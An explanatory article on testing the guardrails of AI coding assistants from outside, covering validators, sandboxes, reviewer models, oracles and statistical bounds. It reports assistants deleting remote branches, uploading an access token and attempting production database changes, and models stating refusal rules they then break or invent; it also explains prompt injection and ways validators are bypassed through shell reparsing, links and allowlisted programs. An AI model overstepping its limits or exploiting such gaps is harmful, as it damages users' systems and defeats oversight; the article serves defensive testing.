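# Testing the guardrails of AI coding assistants from the outside

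## What the guardrails are and what it means to test them from outside

An AI coding assistant consists of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model read files, edit code and run commands on a developer's machine. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two prominent examples. The developer types a request in ordinary language. The model then proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and these steps repeat until the task is done. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) points out that an assistant on a personal laptop usually has the same access rights as the laptop's owner, so it can also reach the owner's passwords and login credentials.

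A guardrail is any rule or mechanism meant to stop the assistant from taking an action it should not take. Assistants can take such actions even when no one is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at the company: the assistant deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. Testing guardrails from outside means finding out what they permit by giving the assistant inputs and watching what it does, without the vendor's inside knowledge.

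### One request, from the user to the operating system

A developer types "run the project's tests" into an AI coding assistant. In many JavaScript projects, the command for this is `npm test`. Up to seven guardrails can act between the developer's request and the running program.

The model receives the sentence together with a system prompt, which holds the vendor's standing instructions and precedes the conversation, and often a file of the developer's instructions for the project. Vendors train their models to refuse some requests outright. The written instructions add limits, such as "do not publish code without asking". A test run gives the model no reason to refuse. When there is a reason, both guardrails work only if the model complies. Vyskočil and colleagues report that assistants sometimes obey written instructions, sometimes disobey them, and sometimes apologise and then disobey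 again. Their evidence is personal experience and other people's reports, and they give no counts. Anthropic states in its documentation that written instructions influence what the model attempts, but only the harness determines what it may do.

The model now produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here the command line) and the command `npm test`. Before anything runs, a part of the harness called the validator checks the call and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. It uses an allowlist of commands that may run without asking and a denylist of commands that may not run. Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then the rules that require asking the user, then the allow rules. It applies the first rule that matches, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. If a command joins several others together, each one has to pass. If the validator can't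 fully parse a command, it asks the user. A developer who has already allowed `npm test` just sees the tests start. However, the rules compare text, and Anthropic warns that a deny rule can miss the same program when the command is written differently.

If the model also tries to save the test output in a log file, the harness checks the file's path. Some paths are links to another location on the disk, so Claude Code checks both the requested path and the location it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex keeps certain folders read-only even inside the project, including the version history and its own settings.

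If no rule settles the question and the developer works in Claude Code's Manual mode, an approval prompt appears. Anthropic's documentation illustrates this same case with a prompt that shows the description "Run the test suite" and the command, and offers to run it once, to stop asking about commands of this form, or to refuse. The weakness of this check is that it depends on the user's attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one (the dangerous command never ran). Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The exact percentage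 may not carry over to developers at work, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic published the numbers in support of a product change.

Anthropic addresses user inattention with auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The harness applies the developer's rules first, but suspends broad rules that would let arbitrary code through. A narrow rule that allows exactly `npm test` stays in force. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project then pass without review, and nearly everything else goes to the second model. That model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the first model's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so a persuasive excuse or a malicious document can't influence it directly. In the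 experiment with paid testers, the reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

Codex has an optional reviewer that judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, so an ordinary test run never reaches it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* and say they do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

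Once the command has passed, the harness starts the test program, and the operating system enforces any further limits. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that test programs started by Codex inherit the limits of its sandbox, and by default they can write only in the workspace and have no network access. Claude Code's sandbox, which the developer has to switch on, limits writing to the project folder and requires approval before a command contacts a new internet domain. By default, sandboxed commands can still read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

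The validator and the reviewer judge a proposed command before it runs, but the text of a command can show little about what it will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The sandbox instead constrains the running process and every process it starts, although sandboxes have gaps too.

| Layer | Who enforces it | Same answer every time? | What an outside tester can observe |
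|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model | No | The reply, and whether a tool call follows |
| Written instructions | The model, if it complies | No | The same, plus the text of the project's own instruction file |
| Allowlist and denylist | The validator | Yes, with the same version and settings | Whether the command runs, stops or triggers a prompt |
| Path checks | The harness | Yes, while the files and links on disk stay the same | Whether the file opens or changes |
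| Approval prompt | The user | No, attention varies | The wording of the prompt and the choices it offers |
| Second model | A separate model | Not reliably | Whether the action runs, and in Claude Code usually the name of the rule behind a block |
| Sandbox | The operating system or a virtual machine | Yes, with the same configuration | Error messages, and the state of files and network traffic afterwards |

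How much work a test takes depends on the third column. Ordinary code gives the same result for the same command, so a tester can reproduce a result at will. A model may refuse a request one day and comply the next, so the tester has to run the test many times and calculate a rate.

Settings matter as much as the version number. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that nobody can override an administrator's deny rule, but that users can widen what the sandbox lets commands read, because the harness merges sandbox rules from several sources and a rule that allows reading overrides one that forbids it. Two testers with the same product can therefore get different but valid results if their settings differ.

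### Prompt injection

Even when the developer is honest and the request is harmless, as in the example, a flaw in the validator matters because of prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in material the assistant reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a project file, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. For example, a test might fail and the model might open a downloaded library's notes to find out why. If the notes contain planted instructions and the model follows them, a stranger has chosen the next command, and it reaches the validator from the honest user's own session. The remaining guardrails then have to stop it without the model's help. Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, tested assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this way. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*,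 he calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and says the actual vulnerabilities were in the harness, which trusted a command at one stage and did not check it again at the next.

### What the tester knows, and how the tester decides

Security testers sort their work by how much they know about the program. N2K CyberWire's *black box testing* defines the method as testing what software does without knowing its internal details. The tester types a request and sees only whether a file changes. White-box testing examines the program's internal structure, according to *White Box Testing* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. Grey-box testing falls between the two and assumes "some knowledge" of the internals, according to NIST's *focused testing*.

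A test of a coding assistant can be black-box at one layer and grey-box at another. OpenAI publishes the default policy of Codex's reviewer in an open-source repository, but the model that applies the policy remains a black box. Codex can also export a log that records whether each tool call was approved or denied, and whether the configuration or the user made the decision. A tester who reads that log is doing grey-box testing. OpenAI also supplies a command that runs any program directly under the Codex sandbox, so a tester can test the sandbox without involving the model.

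Every test needs an oracle, which is a person or procedure that decides whether the guardrail failed. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the general problem of distinguishing correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. To test a guardrail, the tester starts from a stated policy. If the policy forbids writing outside the project folder, the tester can record the contents of a folder outside the project before the run and compare them afterwards. That comparison is a better oracle than the assistant's statement that it changed nothing.

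An oracle can still be wrong in two ways. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls it a miss when the tester believes that a faulty program passed, and a false alarm when the tester believes that a sound program failed. A tester who watches the wrong folder commits a miss. A backup program that writes to the watched folder during the run causes a false alarm.

A guardrail can err by permitting an action that the policy forbids (a false allow) or by stopping one that the policy permits (a false block). Reducing one error tends to increase the other, as Anthropic's published figures for auto mode show. A fast first filter, which leans towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' assistants. Adding a slower second stage to re-examine the flagged actions cut false blocks to 0.4%, but raised false allows from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52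 real actions in which the assistant had overstepped what the user wanted. With so few actions, a single case moves the rate by about two percentage points. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, but their cases were synthetic, so this figure and Anthropic's cannot be used to rank the products.

In a single test run, a false block is less harmful than letting a dangerous action through. Over months, however, false blocks lead users to loosen guardrails or switch them off, and a guardrail that is off lets everything through. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with the word `python`.

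### Who does the testing, and what makes it legitimate

Vendors test their own products first. OpenAI runs campaigns in which people and AI systems attack the Codex reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that these campaigns revealed cases where the reviewer approved commands it should have stopped.

Vendors also hire outsiders. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic the ones that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened auto mode, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Testing on unseen attacks matters because a vendor can always fix the specific cases it has been shown.

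In a second commissioned test, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex reviewer switched on. With permission prompts off and no added safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Nearly all of the resistance therefore came from the models, so the result is little evidence of how well auto mode itself works.

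Independent researchers choose their own targets. Meged reported several rounds of findings to Anthropic, which paid a bounty for each round. He credits the company for paying but objects that payment per bug lets a vendor treat each finding as closed while the underlying weakness remains. His company builds AI agents for penetration testing, so he has an interest in the matter. But a tester hired for two weeks is less likely than an independent researcher to see the same weakness return after several repairs.

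Outside testers use the methods of attackers. NIST describes *penetration testing* as evaluators imitating real attacks to get around a system's security features, often on real systems and data. This work differs from an intrusion first because the tester has permission, either in a contract or through a published reporting programme whose terms the researcher follows. The tests should run on a machine that the tester owns and can lose without harm, such as a disposable virtual machine with dummy credentials and nobody else's data. Testers report their findings privately to the vendor before anyone publishes them. Anthropic asks researchers to report flaws in Claude Code through HackerOne, a platform that passes such reports to companies, to include detailed steps for reproducing the problem, and to allow time for a repair before public disclosure.

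## What testing from outside can prove

If a tester sees an assistant write a file outside the project folder, that proves a guardrail fails, at least in that version and with those settings. Running a thousand commands without seeing such a write proves much less, and how much it proves depends mainly on how the tester chose the commands.

### Policies concern effects, validators read text

A policy like "write nothing outside the project" concerns a command's effects, such as files changing, programs starting and connections opening. The validator mostly judges the command's text, before any effect exists. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of eight coding assistants, bases a formal definition on this difference. In slightly simplified notation, let c be the text of a command, s the state of the machine when the command runs, and E(c, s) the effects that follow. The policy permits some effects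 and forbids the rest. The validator returns V(c), which is "allow", "ask" or "block". A bypass occurs when V(c) is "allow" and E(c, s) contains at least one forbidden effect. A false block occurs when V(c) is "block" and E(c, s) contains none.

Under this definition, a command that looks dangerous but fails with a syntax error is not a bypass, even if the validator allows it. Li therefore ran every test command in an isolated container without any guardrail and counted only those that had a forbidden effect. The definition also separates the validator from the rest of the product. If the validator allows a forbidden write and the sandbox then stops it, the validator has failed but the assistant as a whole has not. A test report should therefore name the guardrail it covers.

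Most of the problems arise because E(c, s) depends on the state s and V(c) does not. After the validator approves a command, a shell (the program that interprets command lines, such as Bash) reads the text again by its own rules. The two readings can differ on where one command ends and the next begins. Each program that the shell starts then interprets its own options, and a program normally used to display files may have an option that writes one. Settings inside a code repository can also name other programs for the version-control tool Git to start. The command `cp report.txt "$OUT"` copies a report to whatever location the variable `OUT` holds when the command runs, which can't be determined from the command's text.

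Li tested the validators of all eight assistants on 55 commands that used only allowlisted inspection programs but still wrote files or started other programs. Every validator allowed some of them, from 9 for the strictest to 47 for the most lenient.

### A toy path check

A small invented example shows the gap between text and effect in two lines of code. A harness should let the assistant write only inside the project folder `/home/ana/app`. One version of the check compares opening characters, and the other compares locations:

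```python
from pathlib import Path

def inside_by_text(path, project):       # wrong
    return path.startswith(project)

def inside_by_location(path, project):   # correct
    return Path(path).resolve().is_relative_to(Path(project).resolve())
```

| Requested path | Opening characters match? | Resolved location | Really inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/app/notes.txt` | Yes | The same | Yes |
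| `/home/ana/app-backup/notes.txt` | Yes | The same | No |
| `/home/ana/app/../notes.txt` | Yes | `/home/ana/notes.txt` | No |
| `/home/ana/app/shared/notes.txt`, where `shared` is a link to `/srv/shared` | Yes | `/srv/shared/notes.txt` | No |
| `/home/ana/./app/notes.txt` | No | `/home/ana/app/notes.txt` | Yes |

The text comparison produces three false allows and, in the last row, a false block. Adding a slash to the end of the project's name fixes only the second row. The correct version first resolves both paths by following links and removing the dots, then compares them folder by folder instead of character by character. No rule about text can get the fourth row right on every machine, because the answer depends on whether `shared` is a link on that machine's disk.

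Even the correct check holds only at the moment it runs. If another program replaces a folder with a link after the check but before the write, the file ends up somewhere else. ShellPlan, Li's alternative to the validators in the study, therefore checks again while opening the file. It walks down from the project folder one folder at a time and refuses to follow links. Before erasing any old content, it confirms that the file has no second name elsewhere on the disk. Li ran 1,000 rounds in which a second program kept swapping a folder for a link that pointed outside the project. No write landed outside the project, but 741 rounds ended in errors that ShellPlan did not handle.

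### What Rice's theorem rules out

A better validator could resolve paths, expand variables and read the scripts that a command starts, but there is a mathematical limit to how far this can go. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which is easy to decide.

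Rice wrote about the results that programs compute, but a file write happens while a program is running. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that deciding in advance that a program will never cause some prohibited event is as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will write outside the project. If we add one such write after the last step of any program that otherwise makes none, the new program breaks the policy exactly when the original program finishes. The checker would therefore also solve the halting problem, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can.

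Rice's theorem rules out only a method that covers all programs, always gives an answer before the program runs, and is never wrong in either direction. It does not prove that every validator has a hole, although people sometimes cite it as proof of this. A validator that blocks everything, for example, has no false allows. Rice himself noted that special methods will exist for particular functions. Questions with a time limit are also decidable, such as whether a program writes any output within its first 20 steps, an example given by Hamlen and colleagues. The theorem does not strictly apply to a real computer, because its memory is finite, but a real computer has far too many possible states for anyone to check them all.

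A validator can be certain of blocking every violation if it enforces a stricter policy that it can always decide, but it will then reject some harmless programs. Hamlen and colleagues call this a conservative approximation. A narrow allowlist works this way only if it limits what commands can do as well as how they are written. An entry for exactly `npm test` limits only the wording, because the command runs a script that the project defines.

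ShellPlan is an example of a list that is narrow in effects. It accepts only part of the shell's language, has a list of permitted options for 20 common programs, and starts those programs itself, so no shell reads the text a second time. For commands made up only of these programs, Li proves a limit on which files they can write and which programs they can start. The proof assumes that the programs behave as specified and that everything outside the project is trustworthy. It does not cover `npm` or test runners such as `pytest`, because they execute the project's own code.

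In recorded sessions of coding assistants, ShellPlan let through 343 of 564 steps that only read data. One assistant, OpenHands, began every command by changing folders, which ShellPlan does not support, and ShellPlan let through none of its 108 steps. Developers would get an approval prompt for each of the 221 steps that ShellPlan did not let through, and users approve nearly all prompts anyway.

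The other approach is to use a sandbox or another execution monitor, which intervenes when the program is about to do something forbidden and so doesn't need the prediction that Rice's theorem rules out. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that this works only for policies that a single run violates at some definite moment. A monitor can enforce "never write outside the project" but not "reveal nothing about the password file", because whether a message reveals anything depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different. A monitor can approximate the second policy by enforcing a stricter one, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send any message once it has read a file.

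Basin, Jugé and colleagues add in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* that a monitor can prevent only the actions it controls, and that it can only observe some actions. For example, if a policy requires a temporary password to be deleted within an hour, the monitor can track the time but cannot stop the deadline from passing.

Schneider's distinction also affects what evidence a tester needs. One observed violation proves that a policy on file writes was broken, but to test a policy on leaks, the tester has to compare several runs that differ only in the secret.

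### What a clean run is worth

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n for large n. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%, since a guardrail that fails 1% of the time has only a 4.9% chance of passing all 300.

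The same formula gives the chance that a test finds a flaw at all. If a guardrail has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, the probability of seeing at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. More than a third of testers who stop at 100 attempts would therefore find no failures.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1% |
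|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

A 1% bound on the failure rate is weak for a tool in daily use. If a company's assistants run 10,000 commands a day, they could still fail up to 100 times a day.

The trials also have to be independent, which can be hard to arrange. Li reports that ShellPlan approved 348 commands from recorded sessions under a read-only policy. Five of them updated Git's index file, which Li's assumptions permit, and none had any other forbidden effect. Li gives an upper bound of 1.09% on the rate of such effects. (The formula above gives 0.86%; Li's figure matches a more cautious type of interval.) But the 348 commands came from only 44 sessions, and commands within a session resemble each other. If each session counted as one trial, the bound would be about 6.6%. The right bound is probably between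 Li's figure and this one.

A tester can also estimate whether further testing is likely to show anything new. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method from wartime codebreaking, and ecologists use it to judge how many species they have yet to find. The tester sorts the results into kinds, counts the kinds that have appeared exactly once, and divides that count by the number of tests. Suppose 2,000 generated commands produce 40 different responses from a validator, judging by the wording of its messages, and six of these responses appeared only once. The chance that the next command produces a new response is then about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%. The estimate works because if the tester sets aside one of the 2,000 results at random, the chance that its kind is missing from the rest is exactly 6 in 2,000.

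*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this estimate to fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs. The species can be, for example, paths through the program's code. For security, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) concludes that if a campaign has exposed no error, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because a first error would itself be something new. The guaranteed accuracy is modest. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n for n tests, which for 2,000 tests allows a typical error of about two percentage points, several times the estimate in the example. In practice, according to Böhme, the estimator seems to do nearly as well as the best available for any distribution.

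For a coding assistant, the harder problem is choosing which kinds to record. A tester who records only "allowed", "asked" and "blocked" will soon have seen each many times, so the estimate drops to zero even though whole rules remain untested. Code coverage gives finer kinds, but measuring it requires access to the program's code or at least to some internal signals.

*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes how later researchers extended Böhme's framework to the risk of stopping a campaign too early. How far to trust such figures is still an open question. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to check related estimates of how much of a program's code fuzzing can ever reach, since nobody can work out the true amount from a real program's code.

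### Attackers, random models and silent updates

These figures apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one command in a million triggers a flaw, 300 random tests have a 0.03% chance of finding it, but an attacker who knows the trigger succeeds every time because an ordinary validator returns the same result for the same text. The attacker can also install the product and search for the trigger in private for as long as it takes.

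In Li's tests, the failure rate depended strongly on the choice of inputs. The validator of Mistral Vibe, an assistant from the French company Mistral, allowed 0.9% of 968 attack commands built from templates. Under the same policy, it allowed 36% of the 55 commands that misuse allowlisted programs. For Codex, the figures were 2.1% and 71%. None of these is a product's overall failure rate, and an attacker would use the second kind of command.

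In Li's tests, ShellPlan protected all eight repository-metadata files that the attack commands targeted, under a policy that allowed writing inside the project. A line-by-line audit of the same version then found that a command could still change repository metadata if certain files had been set up in advance. Audits of two earlier versions had found 14 security flaws. Someone who reads the code looking for flaws approximates an attacker better than a larger random sample does.

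When a test covers the whole assistant and not just the validator, the model adds randomness to the results. Li gave two models the same 46 tasks, each aimed at a particular unwanted effect. The effect occurred in 45 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in 34 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In nine of DeepSeek's twelve remaining trials, the model never issued a command, so the validator had nothing to check. A tester who saw only that no file had changed could easily have credited the validator with these nine results.

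Repeating a test helps account for randomness in the results, but only for the scenarios tested. For example, the 720 runs by Trajectory Labs provide a good deal of evidence about its 72 scenarios but little about others.

Finally, the product may change during the test. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can replace it without changing any version number on the tester's machine. If that happens after 200 of 300 clean trials, only the last 100 describe the current product, and the bound rises from 1% to 3%. The tester may never find out. Recording dates, versions and settings sometimes reveals a change, and rerunning a fixed set of tests will catch one that affects any of their results.

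### Learning the rule from its answers

Instead of hunting for single failures, a tester might try to reconstruct the validator's whole rule from its answers. Computer scientists have worked out what this takes. Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, studied a learner who may ask two types of question about an unknown set of strings. A membership query asks whether one particular string belongs to the set. An equivalence query presents a complete guess at the rule and asks whether it is correct; if it is wrong, the learner receives a string on which the guess and the true rule disagree. With both types of question, Angluin showed, a learner can identify any regular language exactly. (A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states can recognise. Many simple pattern rules are of this type.)

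A tester can make membership queries by submitting commands and watching whether they run. These queries alone can't identify the validator's rule, because infinitely many rules fit any finite list of answers. For example, a validator might block all commands of a certain form except one, which ends in a particular sequence of 20 lowercase letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such sequences, so trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Until the tester hits the right one, every answer fits the simpler rule "block them all". An equivalence query proposing that simpler rule would immediately return the exception as a counterexample.

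However, nobody outside the vendor can answer an equivalence query. Testers usually check the guess on random commands instead. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares equivalence queries with this kind of learning from random samples. If 300 random commands all agree with the guess, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the guess is wrong on at most about 1% of commands drawn in the same way. This is the same bound as for clean runs, and it is just as little use against an attacker, who needs only one command from the remaining 1%.

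Real assistants break other conditions of the theory. The theory requires consistent answers, which a reviewing model cannot guarantee. It also requires the rule to stay fixed while the learner asks questions, but a tester who chooses "don't ask again" at an approval prompt changes the rule. Finally, the rule has to be regular, but shell commands can nest inside one another to any depth, and a rule that follows the nesting correctly is not regular.

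A tester with access to the validator's code can read the rule directly, although no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. Without the code, the tester has only the assistant to ask whether the rule is complete, and its answer is a self-report.

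## Asking the assistant to describe its own rules

A tester can ask an assistant which commands it may run without the user's approval and which files it may change. The answer is a self-report, the assistant's own account of its rules, tools and limits. It takes seconds to get and often reads like an official policy, but its value depends on where the model got the information.

### Where an answer can come from

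One source is the model's context, which is all the text the harness sends it during a session. This includes the system prompt, tool descriptions, the project's instruction file and the results of earlier tool calls. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions in system prompts, examined three publicly available prompts. Claude Code's has 1,490 lines, Codex's has 298, and the one for Google's Gemini CLI has 245. The study attributes the difference to how much each vendor puts in the prompt rather than in tool descriptions, training or the harness. A rule that exists only in the harness doesn't appear in the context.

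The model's training data may also have included the product's documentation, which can be out of date. For example, a model trained before Anthropic made auto mode the default would describe the old default unless something in the context corrected it.

If the model has the harness's program code, it can read the validator's rules there, although it may misread them. If none of these sources contains an answer, the model can still produce one, because language models generate likely text and a list of rules is a likely response to a question about rules.

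| Source of the answer | Guardrails it can reveal | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | Written instructions, available tools, blocks that have already occurred in the session | The paraphrase drops a condition |
| Documentation seen in training | Published rules of the validator, the sandbox and the approval modes | The rule is out of date or belongs to another product |
| Program code the model has read | The validator's actual rules, as far as that code contains them | The model misreads the code, or the code is from another version |
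| Invention | None | The rule sounds plausible but nothing enforces it |

The model cannot see the validator because the validator runs in the harness, after the model has written its tool call. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a control system, AgentWarden, that configures the model and the harness separately. Before a session, AgentWarden writes a list of permitted tools into an instruction file for the model and a list of denied tools into a configuration file for the harness. During the session, another component intercepts every tool call after the model has responded. If the two lists disagreed, the model would report the rules in its instruction file, which would differ from those the harness enforced.

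In any assistant, the model learns about the validator only from the results of its calls. The output of a successful call is usually the same whether a rule allowed the command, the user approved it or no rule covered it. If a call is blocked, the harness may return a message explaining why, which the model can repeat later.

Outside researchers face a similar limit. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. They classed all five as closed-source and could not examine how the products represent a user's permissions internally. They inferred how enforcement worked from task results and, for Claude, logged tool calls.

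A tester can partly separate the sources by asking the same question with and without the harness. If the bare model, called through the vendor's API, outputs the same rule as the full assistant, then it can produce the rule without the session's text, so the rule came from training or invention. If only the full assistant outputs the rule, the context is the more likely source, and the tester can ask for the exact line and look it up.

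### Checking the answers against published prompts

Some vendors publish their system prompts, so a model's description of its prompt can be checked against the actual text. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that tries different ways of getting a model to disclose its instructions, and compared the results with the true text where they had it. They measured semantic similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts' meaning and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.872 for Gemini CLI, 0.671 for Codex and 0.89 for Grok, whose developer, xAI, has published its prompt.

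These scores don't measure the share of rules recovered. A paraphrase that turns "ask before deleting" into "avoid deleting" may still score highly, even though a tester would need to know which rule the prompt contains. Zheng and colleagues tested 41 models and classed only 2% of the recovered prompts as verbatim. Another 29% gave detailed structure and specific rules, and 68% gave little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

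For most of the 41 models, the researchers had no true text to check answers against, so they relied on agreement between repeated answers. Where they could check this method, agreement and accuracy correlated strongly (r = 0.94). But repetition doesn't expose an error that the model makes every time. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those eleven never named the right one. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these models had learned from the output of other companies' models. An assistant could just as consistently describe another product's permission rules as its own.

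### From stated rules to an audit

A tester can treat the self-report as a list of claims and audit it. The tester first asks about the rules in several fresh sessions, because an earlier answer or a blocked command in the same session would influence the next answer. The tester varies the wording of the question and records how many sessions produce each rule. Compound statements are split into single rules, so "I never delete files or publish code without asking" becomes two. The tester then looks up each rule in the current documentation, designs a harmless check, and writes down the predicted result before running it.

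The following rules are invented:

| Stated rule | Documentation | Harmless check | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I ask before writing outside the project folder" | Agrees | Request an empty file in a scratch folder beside the project | A prompt appears, and no file exists until the tester approves |
| "I cannot contact websites you have not approved" | True only with the sandbox on | Request a page from the tester's own web server | The server's log shows no visit before approval |
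| "I can run at most 50 commands per session" | No mention | Request the date 51 times, as separate commands | The 51st command does not run |

The assistant appears to have made up the third rule, but a check takes little effort and shows whether the rule is real for that version and those settings. The tester should also record whether the model issued each tool call, and treat a check without a tool call as incomplete.

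In another invented example, an assistant states 20 rules, and the checks confirm that the product enforces 15 of them. The product enforces 25 rules in all, so the assistant left out ten.

| | Enforced | Not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 15 | 5 |
| Not stated | 10 | Not countable |

Precision, the share of stated rules that are real, is 15/20, or 75%. Recall, the share of real rules that the assistant stated, is 15/25, or 60%. A user may rely on one of the five stated rules that are not enforced and leave a file unprotected. A tester who works only from the assistant's list will miss the ten rules it omits, some of which may have flaws.

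Precision is fairly easy to measure, because the tester has the list of stated rules. Measuring recall requires the total number of enforced rules, which outsiders seldom know for a closed product. If the tester had found only 18 enforced rules, including the 15 that the assistant stated, recall would appear to be 83%. With an open-source harness, the tester can count the rules in the code.

Without the code, the tester can estimate the total number of enforced rules with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose hands-on testing, done without looking at the assistant's list, finds 20 enforced rules, and 12 of these are among the 15 that the assistant correctly stated. The assistant named 12/20, or 60%, of the rules found by hand. If it named the same share of all enforced rules, the total is 15/0.6 = 25. This assumes that the two lists are independent, but both are likely to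 contain the prominent rules and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated recall too high.

### A published audit of stated refusals

The closest published study to such an audit, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026), concerns trained refusals rather than a harness. Mittal asked four models about their policy on 45 categories of harmful request, using a fresh conversation for each category. Five questions covered how the model responds by default, when it refuses, when it complies, how wording affects its response, and how it would state its policy in one sentence. A judge model then classified each policy as "absolute" (no exceptions), "conditional" (named exceptions), "adaptive" (also dependent on how the user frames the request) or "opaque" (too vague to test). In separate conversations, the models answered requests from existing test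 collections, and a fixed procedure compared their behaviour with what the stated policy predicted.

| Model | Policies too vague to test | Agreement between rule and behaviour | Refusals, original wording | Refusals, altered wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 29% | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |

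The most consistent model, o4-mini, also failed to state a rule most often. It refused even to describe its policy on hate speech. DeepSeek's stated policy was to always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it complied with all ten test requests, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. It may have made up this rule because the question asked for its safety policy on a named category, which implied that it had one. Mittal acknowledges that the structured questions may push models towards more absolute statements than they would otherwise make. A tester can check for invented rules by including a few categories in which no restriction is plausible and counting how many rules the assistant states for them.

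Refusals dropped after rewording that included dialect, misspelling and translation, so one successful check confirms a rule for one wording only. For a rule that depends on the model, the tester has to vary the wording of both the original question and the check.

The agreement score corresponds roughly to precision. Mittal could not measure recall, because training does not produce a list of rules to count. The study describes its judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the four tested models, although it is one of them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed on 86.7% of the rule types, and most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini. All four tested models have since been superseded.

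### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

A model's trained refusals are stored in its numerical parameters, not as text it could quote. To report them, the model would need to be able to predict its own behaviour. Researchers call this introspection when the prediction draws on information that outsiders lack.

Later work most often takes *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) as its starting point. The researchers asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" and compared the prediction with the actual response. Before special training, the models did about as well as a guesser who always names the most common answer. The researchers then trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8%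 of the time. In the reverse pairing, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

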